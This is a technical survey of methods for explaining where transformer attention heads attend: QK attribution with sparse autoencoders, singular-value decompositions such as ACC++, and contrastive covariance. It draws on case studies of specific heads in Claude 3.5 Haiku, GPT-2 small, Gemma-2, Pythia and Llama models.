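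To keep the search manageable, Friedman and colleagues considered 10,000 feature pairs for each output feature. They ranked the pairs either by their weights or by their measured effect on a small set of texts. Ranking by measured effect found more of the cases where the output feature was active, but also produced more false alarms.

For most features, around 100 skip-gram rules gave a good approximation, though that is still a lot to read for one feature of one head. The fit was generally worse in later layers, where features also needed more rules. The test was easier than real use, because the rules only had to distinguish the texts on which a feature was most active from texts on which it was completely inactive.

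Absence rules were common. The paper's figures range from over a quarter of features in the first layer to a majority of those with a skip-gram rule. To confirm the effect, Friedman and colleagues added the distracting word to the start of texts that activated a first-layer feature. The feature's activation fell, and fell further with each extra copy of the word. People who interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it would easily miss an absence rule, since the distracting word is mostly missing from those texts. QK attribution misses absence rules for the same reason. When a web address has no "twitter" nearby, no "twitter" feature is active, so none appears in the list.

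Friedman and colleagues report several difficulties with the approach. One is that their rules use a single feature at each position, but a score is a sum over many pairs of features. For example, the pair "if" and "then" might raise the score, while a pair of positional features cancels the increase because the two words are far apart.

The search also assumes that the head copies the same feature that attracts its attention, which is often false. An induction head, for example, attends to a position because of the record there of the previous token, but copies the token at that position. Rules in terms of actual words are only straightforward in the first layer. In later layers, each input feature needs its own rules, so the descriptions get longer, and they leave out whatever the MLPs contribute.

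### Errors, dictionaries and single prompts

SAE errors matter more when two reconstructions are multiplied than when they are added. Suppose a head matches on a single direction, and the SAE captures 80% of the relevant signal at each position. The terms without any error then account for 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the score. Kamath and colleagues keep the error terms in the list, so a reader can see how much they contribute, while Friedman and colleagues and Liu and Deng leave them out. Errors in the wider graph can also prevent an explanation from going further back. In the World War II question, Kamath and colleagues found features for correct answers that drew the heads' attention, but error nodes hid much of how the model had computed those features.

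The list also depends on the SAE's dictionary. Suppose one SAE has a single feature for names, and the pair that matches names with names contributes 4 to a score. Another SAE might split that feature into two, each with half the original's contribution at both positions. The same match then appears as four terms of 1, and an unrelated pair worth 1.5 moves to the top. The score hasn't changed, but a researcher who reads only the top few terms would explain it differently.

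A standard SAE also learns to reproduce the whole residual stream, most of which may be irrelevant to a given head. In *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Wynroe and Sharkey (2024) instead trained dictionaries to reproduce attention patterns. They could then discard over 99.9% of the possible feature pairs in a layer, but many of the remaining pairs were hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues don't use trained dictionaries.

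Even a complete list of feature pairs for one prompt doesn't describe how the head behaves in general. Kamath and colleagues name each head after its role on the prompt they are studying, and say they don't expect that to be its only role on other prompts. The lists also explain an attention score rather than the final attention weight, which depends on the scores of all the other keys too. The method needs a further adjustment in models with rotary position embeddings, which make the score depend on the distance between the two tokens.

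Newer tools make it easier to check an explanation on more text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive viewer for individual heads. The published code, Anthropic's *headvis*, shows the dataset texts on which a head is most active and can break down individual attention weights into feature pairs. A researcher who finds a pair on one prompt can see whether it also explains the head's attention on others.

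## What query-key attribution has found in particular heads

Kamath and colleagues tried QK attribution in Claude 3.5 Haiku on prompts that attribution graphs with frozen attention had left unexplained. They tested most of the resulting explanations by steering a feature on only the query side or only the key side. Luger and colleagues later studied more heads in the same model, starting from how each head behaves across a large body of text.

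### Why the model repeats "Sally"

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the model follows the two steps of the induction circuit. Some heads bring information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". Later heads attend from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally" and copy the name.

Most of the edges in the first step link an "Aunt" feature to a feature for "the last token was Aunt", and nearly all the strong ones run through the same group of heads. In the textbook induction circuit, a head that attends one position back makes this link. On this prompt, though, content explains most of the heads' attention scores. Query-side features for a first name match key-side features for a title that comes before a name, which are active on words such as "Mr." and "Aunt". Kamath and colleagues did not analyze the role of position. Position probably matters too, because in a text that names several people, each name should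 be linked to the nearest title.

In the second step, two matches raise the score of "Sally". One applies to any name, and the other only to the name of an aunt or uncle. If the text also mentioned a neighbor called Tom, the first match would raise the score of "Tom", but the second would not.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose heads with high loadings between the two tokens, roughly 3% to 10% of all the heads in the model. They scaled the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in those heads' QK circuits. With the features removed, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt instead, so it had lost only the link to this particular aunt. Because the edit changed only the keys, the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. This shows that the features affect the answer through attention.

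### Compensation by other heads

Up to a tenth of the model's heads is a lot for one copied name. So many are probably needed because heads in later layers compensate, since freezing the other heads' patterns cut the number by more than half.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) named this kind of compensation after the mythical creature that regrew its heads. When the researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might encourage backups.

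*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for individual heads in several models, using the 2% of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was imperfect. It occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no attention layer after them, so shifts in attention can't account for all of it.

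The freezing experiment is more specific, because holding the other heads' patterns fixed blocks only the responses that work through attention. But Kamath and colleagues leave a detailed study of the effect to future work.

Head loadings can also miss heads that compensate for others. A backup head that attends to "Sally" only when other heads fail will have a loading near zero on the recorded run, so a researcher won't find it by reading the list of loadings.

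### Choosing an answer in a multiple-choice question

In the World War II question, a fairly small group of heads leads the model to choose B, the option with the year 1945. Their keys respond to "correct answer" features on the option's tokens. The query-side bias matches these features, so the heads by default tend to attend to correct answers. A query-side feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question strengthens the match.

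As a test, the researchers suppressed the "correct answer" features on the key side for option B, and in further runs also added them to option A or option C. The model's answer changed to whichever option received them. For each option, they steered all the tokens from its text up to the next option's text, including the line break and the next label, so the result doesn't show exactly which token the heads rely on.

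Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports the same kind of match for a set of 129 two-option questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly when asked plainly.

How the model identifies 1945 as correct is less clear. In the graph, the "correct answer" features seem to come from both features on "1945" that link it to the end of the war and "end of World War 2" features on the question. Because of the error nodes mentioned earlier, the explanation stops just before the model compares the option with the question, a step that also depends on attention.

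A post on the forum LessWrong, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, argues that such features can't be the whole mechanism. If the options come before the question, the model can't mark the correct one as it processes them, because no position can attend to later text. The same problem can arise when the question comes first. If the model has to pick the winning hand in rock-paper-scissors, it can't determine whether the first option wins until it has processed the second.

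The post also reports an experiment on three Llama 3 models, each tested on a type of question that it answered with at least 90% accuracy in both orders. For each order, the author listed the heads that together supplied 80% of the direct effect on the correct answer. The two lists were nearly identical and ranked the top heads the same way. The author concludes that these models mainly use some other mechanism, since "correct answer" features would not work when the question comes last.

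This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a list of heads doesn't show what the heads match on. The same head could match "correct answer" features when the question comes first, and match the question's content with an option's content when the question comes last. The post acknowledges that the two mechanisms might share heads, and that its method misses indirect effects. QK attributions for the same heads in both orders would help settle this. The steering experiment is good evidence that Claude uses these features when the question comes first, but it provides little evidence about the other order.

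### Opposites

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is") with *grand* ("big"). Earlier attribution graphs had shown features for "small" feeding features for "large". The researchers suspected that "opposite heads" reversed the meaning of what they copied, but couldn't explain why those heads were active on this prompt.

Kamath and colleagues used head loadings to trace these edges to a limited group of heads, whose queries use features for "opposite" and whose keys use features for adjectives. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features on the query side, the model began to predict *petit* itself and near-synonyms such as *peu* and *faible*. Suppressing the adjective features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect. The idea of smallness presumably still reached the end of the prompt through other heads,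 which did not reverse it.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* examines a similar English prompt, "The opposite of 'large' is", in GPT-2. In a version retrained to use few attention connections, five heads carried 80% of the influence from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. The researchers say their results agree with those of Kamath and colleagues, but the agreement is loose. In the retrained GPT-2, the features for "opposite" mainly affected the keys, while the queries depended mostly on features for tokens in brackets or quotation marks. In Claude, by contrast, suppressing "opposite" features in the queries changed the answer.

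### Checking whether a statement is correct

When Claude 3.5 Haiku judges a statement that a banana is yellow, different heads carry the influence of "banana" than when the statement says it is red. Kamath and colleagues call the heads that are active for correct statements concordance heads, and those that are active for incorrect statements discordance heads. Both kinds attend from the color word back to "banana", and QK attribution showed that they behave differently because the combination of "yellow" and "banana" raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores, while the combination of "red" and "banana" does the reverse.

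Suppose each combination adds 2 to a head's score for "banana" or subtracts 2 from it, and the only other position has a score of 0. With "yellow", the concordance head gives "banana" a weight of 0.88 and the discordance head gives it 0.12. With "red", the weights swap. The vector at "banana" can be identical in both cases because the answer depends on which head gives it more weight.

The concordance heads' OV circuit turns features of the banana into a feature for "plausible properties of things", while the discordance heads' OV circuit turns them into a feature for "discordant statements". These activate later features for correct answers or false statements, which lead to "Yes" or "No" respectively. Kamath and colleagues are still unsure exactly which information at "banana" the OV circuits use.

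In a test of the circuit on the yellow version, adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" feature on the query side of these heads made the concordance heads attend less to "banana" and the discordance heads attend more. The answer changed from "Yes" to "No" even with moderate steering. Scaling the output of a single head also changed the answer, though combining several heads worked better.

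Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. They have not shown that the concordance heads check different aspects.

The heads' weights support the basic account without relying on features. The eigenvalues of W_QK, which describe how the matrix stretches or reverses certain directions, were mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads. Positive eigenvalues tend to give similar vectors a high score, while negative ones tend to give them a low score.

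The same heads seem to check simple sums. Given "18+5=23?", the model answers "Yes", and if the 5 becomes a 6, it answers "No". At "23", query-side features for numbers 5 apart interact with the key-side feature for the second number. A 5 raises the concordance heads' scores, and a 6 raises the discordance heads' scores. Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that the model first computes the sum and then compares it with 23. Their evidence here is attention patterns and attributions, without the steering that supports the banana case.

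Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, reached a similar conclusion in four small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. The models had to judge worked solutions to word problems, some with an error such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." The researchers found "consistency heads" that attend strongly between the digits of the two results when the digits match, and other heads that attend strongly when they differ.

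If both results contain the same error, as in "5 + 8 = 16" and "Jane has 16 apples", the digits match and the models usually miss the mistake. Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged only about 12% of these cases correctly, meaning it rejected the wrong solution and accepted the error-free version. Bertolazzi and colleagues then patched six consistency heads with their activations from a prompt in which the two numbers disagreed, which was enough to control whether the model detected the error.

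All four models could compute the sums with 100% accuracy, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the repeated errors they missed. A probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the correct result from the residual stream, succeeded only in the higher layers, after the middle-layer heads had compared the digits. Adding a vector from a high layer to an early one greatly improved the detection of repeated errors.

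Both studies support the claim that a model can check an answer without first computing it. One patches a head's output, which replaces both where the head attended and what it copied. The other steers only a head's queries, which isolates attention more closely because it changes what the head copies only by changing where it attends. Consistency heads compare two stated numbers, while the concordance heads in Claude respond to a relation between a number and the sum that contains it.

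### Matching words by rhyme

Luger and colleagues found many induction heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Those in early layers often match exact words, while those in middle layers make looser matches, such as between translations, antonyms or the first items of two lists.

One of these heads matches rhymes. In a poem where one line ends in "dream" and a later line ends in "gleam", it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". An ordinary induction head would do this only if the earlier line also ended in "gleam". The strongest query-side feature marks an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and it matches a key-side feature for a line break after an "ee" sound.

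The head copies line breaks as an exact induction head would, reading a feature for "this token is a line break" and writing one for "say a line break". It predicts that the line will end after "gleam", which is already in the text when the head attends, so it doesn't help the model find a rhyming word. A researcher who looked only at the OV circuit would see the copying but miss the role of rhyme in the head's attention.

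The evidence for this head consists of attributions on an example from real text. Luger and colleagues report no steering experiment for it, so the causal evidence is weaker than for the heads studied on the "Aunt Sally" prompt.

### Attending to the item that does not belong

Another head in the middle layers responds mainly to places, and also to some people and teams. Its attention looked odd at first. In a text about basketball, it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. In sentences that Luger and colleagues wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

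A later test used 185 generated sentences, each of which listed five cities and stated that all were in one country, although one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If the head's attention were unrelated to geography, this would have happened about 20% of the time.

To find the reason, Luger and colleagues computed the head's query vector for each country and its key vector for each city, then subtracted each set's average from its vectors. The cosine similarity between a country's query and the keys of its own cities averaged -0.47, compared with +0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities were slightly similar, at +0.17, so the head's query and key matrices reverse the relationship.

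The head therefore attends to the foreign city mostly because it suppresses the others. Suppose the four cities that belong get a score of -2 and the foreign one gets 0. After the softmax, the foreign city has a weight of 0.65 and each of the others has about 0.09, even though nothing in the query matches the foreign city. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression.

In a real passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87, which was hard to understand from the words alone. In the QK attribution, the strongest pair combined an Ivory Coast feature in the query with a Zambian feature in the key. An earlier head had written the Zambian feature at "a" after attending from there to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. This is K-composition, as in the induction circuit.

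Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, the attention was 0.10, and across 51 other African countries the median was 0.27. This fits the idea that a match suppresses attention, but a mismatch alone doesn't explain the original 0.87, because most foreign countries produced much less attention than Ivory Coast did. The Ivory Coast and Zambian features also raised the score, whereas foreign pairs in the test with cities were close to neutral on average.

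On ordinary text, the pattern is often hard to see. Some of the examples where the head is most active don't involve places, and in others it attends between places in the same region, with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues think they have explained only part of what the head does with places. The 98% figure applies to one kind of sentence and doesn't show that suppression is the head's main role.

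### From chosen prompts to ordinary text

In several of these cases, the position a head attends to depends on something abstract, such as a rhyme or a correct answer, while the copying is simple. The antonym and concordance heads, however, also transform what they read.

It is unclear how common such clear matches are. Kamath and colleagues chose short prompts with one obvious choice to explain, and describe their cases as first attempts. Luger and colleagues report that a head's behavior across ordinary text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. For example, the multiple-choice heads also did related work on texts that contained no questions.

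Researchers can now look for similar heads in other models. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced public pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, with a search tool that ranks heads by measures such as how much they behave like induction heads. The pages show which tokens each head attends to, which is enough to find a head that repeats a species name, as in Lin and Chanin's example from Qwen3.5-0.8B. But this would not have explained why "Ivory" attended to "a", because the Zambian feature there can't be seen from the word itself.

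## Finding the directions a head matches on without a trained dictionary

QK attribution needs a sparse autoencoder, and anything the autoencoder fails to capture ends up in error terms that nobody can interpret. Researchers can avoid using an autoencoder by taking candidate directions from the head's own weights, or by comparing the head's queries and keys across prompts designed to differ in one property.

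### Splitting the query-key matrix

Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple pieces. For W_QK the result is

W_QK = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each piece pairs a query-side direction u_i with a key-side direction v_i. Its strength σ_i, the singular value, is never negative. The query-side directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the key-side directions. Substituting the sum into the score gives

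score(q, k) = Σ_i σ_i (u_iᵀ x_q)(v_iᵀ x_k) / √d_head

Each query-side direction interacts only with its paired key-side direction, so a head's attention score in GPT-2 small is the exact sum of at most 64 terms. QK attribution can have thousands of terms.

A singular direction can be one feature or a mixture of several, and the weights alone don't show which. The toy head that attended to "Sue" for two separate reasons had a table with a 4 and a 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If its features have length 1 and are at right angles, SVD returns exactly those features, with strengths of 4 and 1. The other toy head, whose table had rank 1, has a single pair of directions with a strength of 5. Each direction in the pair mixes the feature for "Mary" and the feature for an aunt's name in a ratio of 2 to 1.

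### Why a few directions carry most of a score

Franco and Crovella applied this decomposition to GPT-2 small on 256 prompts from the indirect object identification task. For each score, they treated the largest group of terms whose sum was zero or less as noise and set it aside. Usually 20 or fewer terms remained, and often just 2 or 3. They call this sparse attention decomposition, and also found it on 256 unrelated texts.

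The terms that contribute most to a score are often not the ones with the largest singular values, because a strong direction adds nothing if the text has no component along it. Near-zero singular values therefore don't explain why so few terms matter. Franco and Crovella suggest that training does. Suppose a head must give a high score when vector x on the query side is paired with vector y on the key side. Of all single terms with a given strength, the one that gives the highest score has its query-side direction along x and its key-side direction along y. Training may therefore build a term for each match the head needs, and only a few of those matches are relevant to any one pair of tokens.

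The number of directions varied with the head's function. A previous token head relied mostly on one, which may be enough to recognize an adjacent position. An S-inhibition head consistently used about six. A head that detects repeated tokens used a broad range, presumably because checking that two tokens are identical requires comparing them in every respect.

Knowing the directions makes it easier to find which earlier heads caused the attention. Almost every earlier head writes something that affects a later head's score, so a list of contributions is very noisy. When Franco and Crovella counted only what each head wrote along the few important directions, three of the known S-inhibition heads stood out as inputs to one of the name movers. They traced the whole circuit this way, then kept only its most frequent connections. About half of the remaining heads were in the circuit that Wang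 and colleagues had identified, and these made up 69% of that circuit.

Removing one of the traced contributions usually made the model worse at the task, and doubling it usually made the model better. These edits barely changed the residual vector, which generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999 with the original.

### From sparse decomposition to ACC++

Franco and Crovella developed this into a method called attention-causal communication (ACC) in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025). The aim, as they explain in the poster *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, is to find the smallest sets of upstream components and directions such that the head would not have attended if those components had not written along those directions. A signal is what a component writes along one of these directions.

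The softmax makes this hard to compute because it isn't linear. ACC replaces the softmax with relative attention, which is the score of the chosen position minus the average score of the others. For the original toy head, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the relative attention on the first position is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Relative attention is linear in the scores, so it can be divided among directions and components.

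Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, made two main changes and called the result ACC++. ACC had selected directions and components separately, whereas ACC++ treats every combination of one component and one direction as its own candidate. It also measures each candidate's effect on the actual attention weight, since the linear substitute had brought in components that made little difference after the softmax. The method has four steps:

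1. Choose a head and a pair of positions between which it attends strongly.
2. Split the residual vector at the query position into the outputs of all upstream components, which are the token embedding, the earlier heads and the earlier MLPs.
3. Project each output onto each of the head's query-side singular directions. Every result is a candidate signal. A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small has 118 upstream components and 64 directions, which makes 7,552 candidates.
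4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, then remove them one at a time from the top, recomputing the weight after each removal, until it falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.

The same procedure then runs on the key side, where removing a candidate means removing what the component wrote along that direction at every position, because the attention weight on each key depends on all the keys. For models with rotary position embeddings, the method first adjusts the input vectors for position, so each head still needs only one SVD.

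The ranking uses integrated gradients, which averages a candidate's influence as all the scores grow from zero to their real values. The threshold is a constant, between 1.5 and 2.5, divided by the number of positions the head can read. With 15 positions and a constant of 2.5, the weight has to fall below 0.17. Franco and colleagues chose this range from the distribution of attention weights in their data, and say a more principled rule is still missing.

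In the toy head, the query is (2, 1) and the first position has a weight of 0.67. Suppose each number in the query corresponds to a singular direction, and an earlier head supplied 1.5 of the 2. Removing that signal leaves a query of (0.5, 1), and the weight on the first position drops to 0.31. With a constant of 1.5 divided by three positions, the threshold is 0.5. The weight is now below it, so the search stops and returns one signal.

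To trace a whole circuit, ACC++ starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit. It explains the attention of each head among them, then the attention of the heads that sent the signals, and so on back through the model. It removes signals by calculation on vectors recorded in a single forward pass, so other heads can't compensate as they do after patching. This also means that a removal shows only that the head would have attended elsewhere, not that the model's answer would have changed. Franco and colleagues therefore also edited signals in the running model, which affected its performance more than editing random signals did.

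### Smaller graphs

On the indirect object task, the graphs from ACC++ were much smaller than those from ACC. The table gives averages per prompt:

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |

A person could read 215 edges, but not 7,000. The smaller graphs matched circuits from earlier studies about as well as the larger ones, which suggests that most of the discarded edges were noise.

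Some of the reduction also comes from the stopping rule. The search ends once it has removed enough signals to break the attention, which may not be all the signals that supported it. If one strong signal and five weak ones all raise a weight, removing the strong one may be enough, in which case the weak ones never enter the graph. An ACC++ graph is therefore better evidence that the edges in it matter than that the missing edges don't matter.

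### What the signals mean

A singular direction doesn't come with a description of what it represents, so Franco and colleagues used a language model to write one. They searched 10,000 texts for the pairs of tokens that matched each signal most strongly, and gave the top 40 examples to the model, which wrote a short description. A language model acting as judge then saw 20 of these examples mixed with 20 random ones and decided which of them fitted the description.

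They did this for 13,000 to 22,000 signals per model, all from 100 prompts of the indirect object task. They counted a signal as interpretable if the judge accepted the description significantly more often for the real examples than for the random ones. By this standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

Franco and colleagues acknowledge that this is a low bar, since it separates signals from noise but doesn't measure how good a description is. The judge's median accuracy was 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 in the three models, where guessing would give 0.50. An earlier study of SAE features had reported 0.76. Accuracy was lowest for the largest model, which is discouraging for work on even larger models, although three models from different families can't establish a trend.

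One of the traced prompts was "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma-2 2B completes with "Austin". According to the graph, the MLP in layer 17 writes a signal at "is" that makes a head in the next layer query for geographic associations. The head attends to "Dallas" and retrieves "Austin". An attribution graph with frozen attention leaves out that signal. However, ACC++ does not trace back through MLPs, so the graph doesn't show why the MLP wrote it.

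### Different prompts, different circuits

Since ACC++ makes a separate graph for each prompt, Franco and colleagues could check whether a model always solves the same task in the same way. They used 15 differently worded templates for the indirect object prompts and varied whether the correct name came first or second. They then grouped the circuits by how many edges and directions they shared.

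In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups based on the order of the names, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they fell into a larger number of small groups based on the wording.

The two groups in GPT-2 small use many of the same heads, but one of the main name movers receives very different signals. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". An S-inhibition head writes a matching signal at the final "to", and the name mover attends to "Kelly". This signal can't work when the correct name comes first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". The signals on those prompts are described more vaguely, for example as marking tokens that repeat or mirror an earlier element.

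Wang and colleagues averaged over both name orders to find their circuit, which could have hidden a difference like this. Their finding that the S-inhibition heads send a strong position signal fits the new account, which also specifies the kind of position. The groups are firmer evidence than the descriptions because they depend only on which edges and directions the circuits share.

Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages. In the multilingual model mGPT, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. Related languages tended to have more similar circuits. The correlation between circuit distance and genetic distance was 0.88, but it is based on only six language pairs.

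### When singular directions match features

Singular directions are easier to interpret if each one corresponds to a single feature, as several earlier studies assumed. *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip and colleagues, 2024) used SVD to study image models, and *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) used it to look for independent computations inside a single head. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) examines when this assumption holds.

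The first experiment used a small model whose features could be observed directly. The model had to store 20 features in 10 dimensions and reconstruct them, while an attention head learned to attend whenever one particular feature appeared in the query and another in the key. After training, the head had one large singular value, and the two singular directions for that value matched the two features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to detect, all the relevant features still matched singular directions.

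The mathematical argument covers a head that looks for a single pair, a query-side feature x and a key-side feature y. Training with enough data leads to

W_QK = α (Σ_X⁻¹ x)(Σ_Y⁻¹ y)ᵀ

Here α is a positive constant, and Σ_X and Σ_Y describe how all the query-side and key-side features are spread through the space. If the features are spread evenly, Σ_X and Σ_Y only change the scale, and the singular directions are exactly x and y. If some directions are crowded, the singular directions tilt away from them, which reduces the head's response to the wrong features, and they only approximate x and y.

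The theorem for the approximate case guarantees that the singular directions are within about 15 degrees of the features if the spread is uneven by at most 5% in any direction on both sides. Above roughly 11%, it guarantees nothing. These are worst-case limits, and the singular directions may still match the features well beyond them, but features in real models may be far less evenly spread.

When a head looks for several pairs of features, its singular directions may not match them, because singular directions have to be at right angles and features don't. In the small model, training solved this by moving the relevant features until they were at right angles too. A separate theorem supports this for two pairs, provided that the model is penalized when features overlap and can separate them without making its attention less accurate.

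The match also depends on how many pairs the head detects and how strong they are. When the small model's head had more pairs to detect than dimensions, the least important pairs shared one direction, though most of the others kept their own. Some matches also failed when features appeared in only a few percent of inputs. Every pair in these experiments had a different target strength. If two pairs had exactly the same strength, SVD could return any rotation of their directions, because every rotation would describe the matrix equally well.

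The evidence from real models is indirect. The researchers followed 12 heads through the training of Pythia-160M on one indirect object prompt. By the end, one to four directions were typically enough to account for a head's relative attention. This sparsity disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular directions but kept the singular values, so the matrix's low rank alone doesn't explain it.

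This shows that the heads rely on a few special directions, but not that each direction is one feature. The toy head with the blended direction would pass the same test perfectly, because its scores always come from a single term.

### Comparing matched and mismatched keys

Lee and colleagues start from a property that they expect a head to use, and look for the directions that carry it. They collect many queries, and for each one they take keys that match it on the property and keys that don't. For both groups they compute the average of q kᵀ, a table that multiplies every number in the query by every number in the key. The difference between the two averages is the contrastive covariance:

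ΔC = average of q kᵀ over matched pairs − average of q kᵀ over mismatched pairs

Suppose queries and keys have two numbers each. The first is 1 for animals and −1 for plants, and the second is 1 for large things and −1 for small ones. To isolate the first property, the researcher pairs each query with a key of the same kind (matched) and a key of the other kind (mismatched), and lets size vary at random in both groups. The query's first number times the key's first number is always 1 in matched pairs and −1 in mismatched pairs, a difference of 2. Every other product averages zero in both groups. ΔC therefore has a 2 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere, which identifies the direction that separates animals from plants.

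In this example, if the matched keys also had the same size as the query and the mismatched keys had a different size, ΔC would contain a second 2, and the method would wrongly include size in the difference between animals and plants.

In general, SVD of ΔC gives the query-side and key-side directions that carry the property. The number of directions needed to capture 99% of the sum of ΔC's squared entries is an estimate of the property's rank.

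Lee and colleagues tested this method on single attention heads trained to find one item among 16. Each item had two hidden properties, and the query specified both. The method recovered the correct rank of each property when the head had enough dimensions for both. With too few dimensions, the head represented the properties in shared directions, and the rank estimates were wrong.

They also swapped the recovered parts of two keys, so that the wrong item carried the right item's properties. Swapping both properties moved all the attention to the wrong item, while swapping random directions moved much less of it.

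### Categories and boxes in larger models

Lee and colleagues first studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that pick out the members of a category from a list, such as all the fruits. Using 2,000 prompts, they found that one direction was enough for each of the categories fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries. Queries for a category lined up with the keys of its members. Swapping the part of the keys that lies along these five directions moved only some of the attention from, say, a fruit to an animal, so the heads must also use something else.

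Lee and colleagues then used prompts that place nine objects in nine boxes and ask where one of them is, such as "Which box is the jam in?" A head could find the box by its order, since the jam was mentioned second, or by the word "jam" itself. To separate the two, they shuffled the order while keeping the queried object the same, then changed the object while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Order usually took up 2 or 3 directions, while the object's identity took up 9 or 10. Swapping both parts of the keys shifted most of the attention to another box.

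With the keys fixed, the score is linear in the query, so the researchers could also divide each score into a part from order, a part from the object's identity and an unexplained remainder. In one example, the head relied more on identity than on order, and each part also gave some support to a wrong box. Small errors like these would be hard to see in the attention pattern, because the softmax leaves little weight on the losing boxes. The division depends slightly on whether the researchers remove order or identity first, because any direction the two share counts toward the one removed first.

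In Qwen 3 4B Instruct, Lee and colleagues also found directions for categories and for objects in boxes, so the results aren't specific to Llama. But real prompts are harder to control than the inputs to the trained toy heads. Fruits differ from vehicles in many ways besides their category, so a direction that separates them in these lists may partly reflect another difference.

### Choosing between the methods

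The methods make different assumptions, and so they fail in different places:

| | Feature dictionary | Singular directions | Contrastive covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed first | A trained SAE | The head's weights and one prompt | A property to test and a large set of prompts |
| Main assumption | The head uses the features in the dictionary | The head's features line up with its singular directions | Matched and mismatched keys differ only in the property |
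| Result | Pairs of described features | Unnamed directions, and the components that wrote along them | Query and key directions for a named property |
| Likely to miss | Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct | Separate features blended in one direction | Any property that nobody thought to test |

Singular directions take the least compute to find, but working out what they represent takes much more. Franco and colleagues used a language model with 70 billion parameters to describe the signals of models with at most a few billion. Training an SAE takes more compute than finding singular directions, but all heads that read from the same point in the model can share its features, so researchers can describe the features once and compare heads directly. Each head has its own singular directions, and the same concept may look different in two heads.

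Unlike the other two methods, SVD splits the whole attention score into directions, with no remainder. But a direction without a convincing description is as unexplained as a remainder would be, and in Gemma-2 2B more than two thirds of the signals had no convincing description.

When a head's purpose is unknown, ACC++ can suggest a property to test with contrastive covariance, which can't suggest one itself. The signal for the second item in a pair is a good candidate. A researcher could write prompts in which the same name comes first in half the prompts and second in the rest, then check whether ΔC points along the direction that ACC++ found. Lee and colleagues warn that some cases will be harder, because two directions in one head may both make it attend to the same token, and the head's behavior then doesn't show how the directions differ.

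## How scores become a pattern: competition and position

QK attribution and the methods based on singular directions start from the attention score. Fully explaining one score may not explain the pattern, because the weight a key receives depends on the other keys' scores too. In many models the score also depends on the distance between the two tokens, which may not be represented anywhere in the residual stream.

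### Only differences between keys count

If a head adds the same amount c to every score, the softmax multiplies every exponential by exp(c). The same factor appears in the total it divides by, so it cancels and the weights stay the same. The ratio between two weights depends only on the difference between their scores:

weight(q, a) / weight(q, b) = exp(score(q, a) − score(q, b))

Suppose a head gives "Sally" a score of 7 and "Tom" a score of 5. Both get 5 from a match on names, and "Sally" gets another 2 from a match on aunts. The head gives "Sally" about 7.4 times the weight of "Tom", and the whole difference comes from the aunt match. A list of contributions to the score of "Sally", sorted by size, would still put the name match first.

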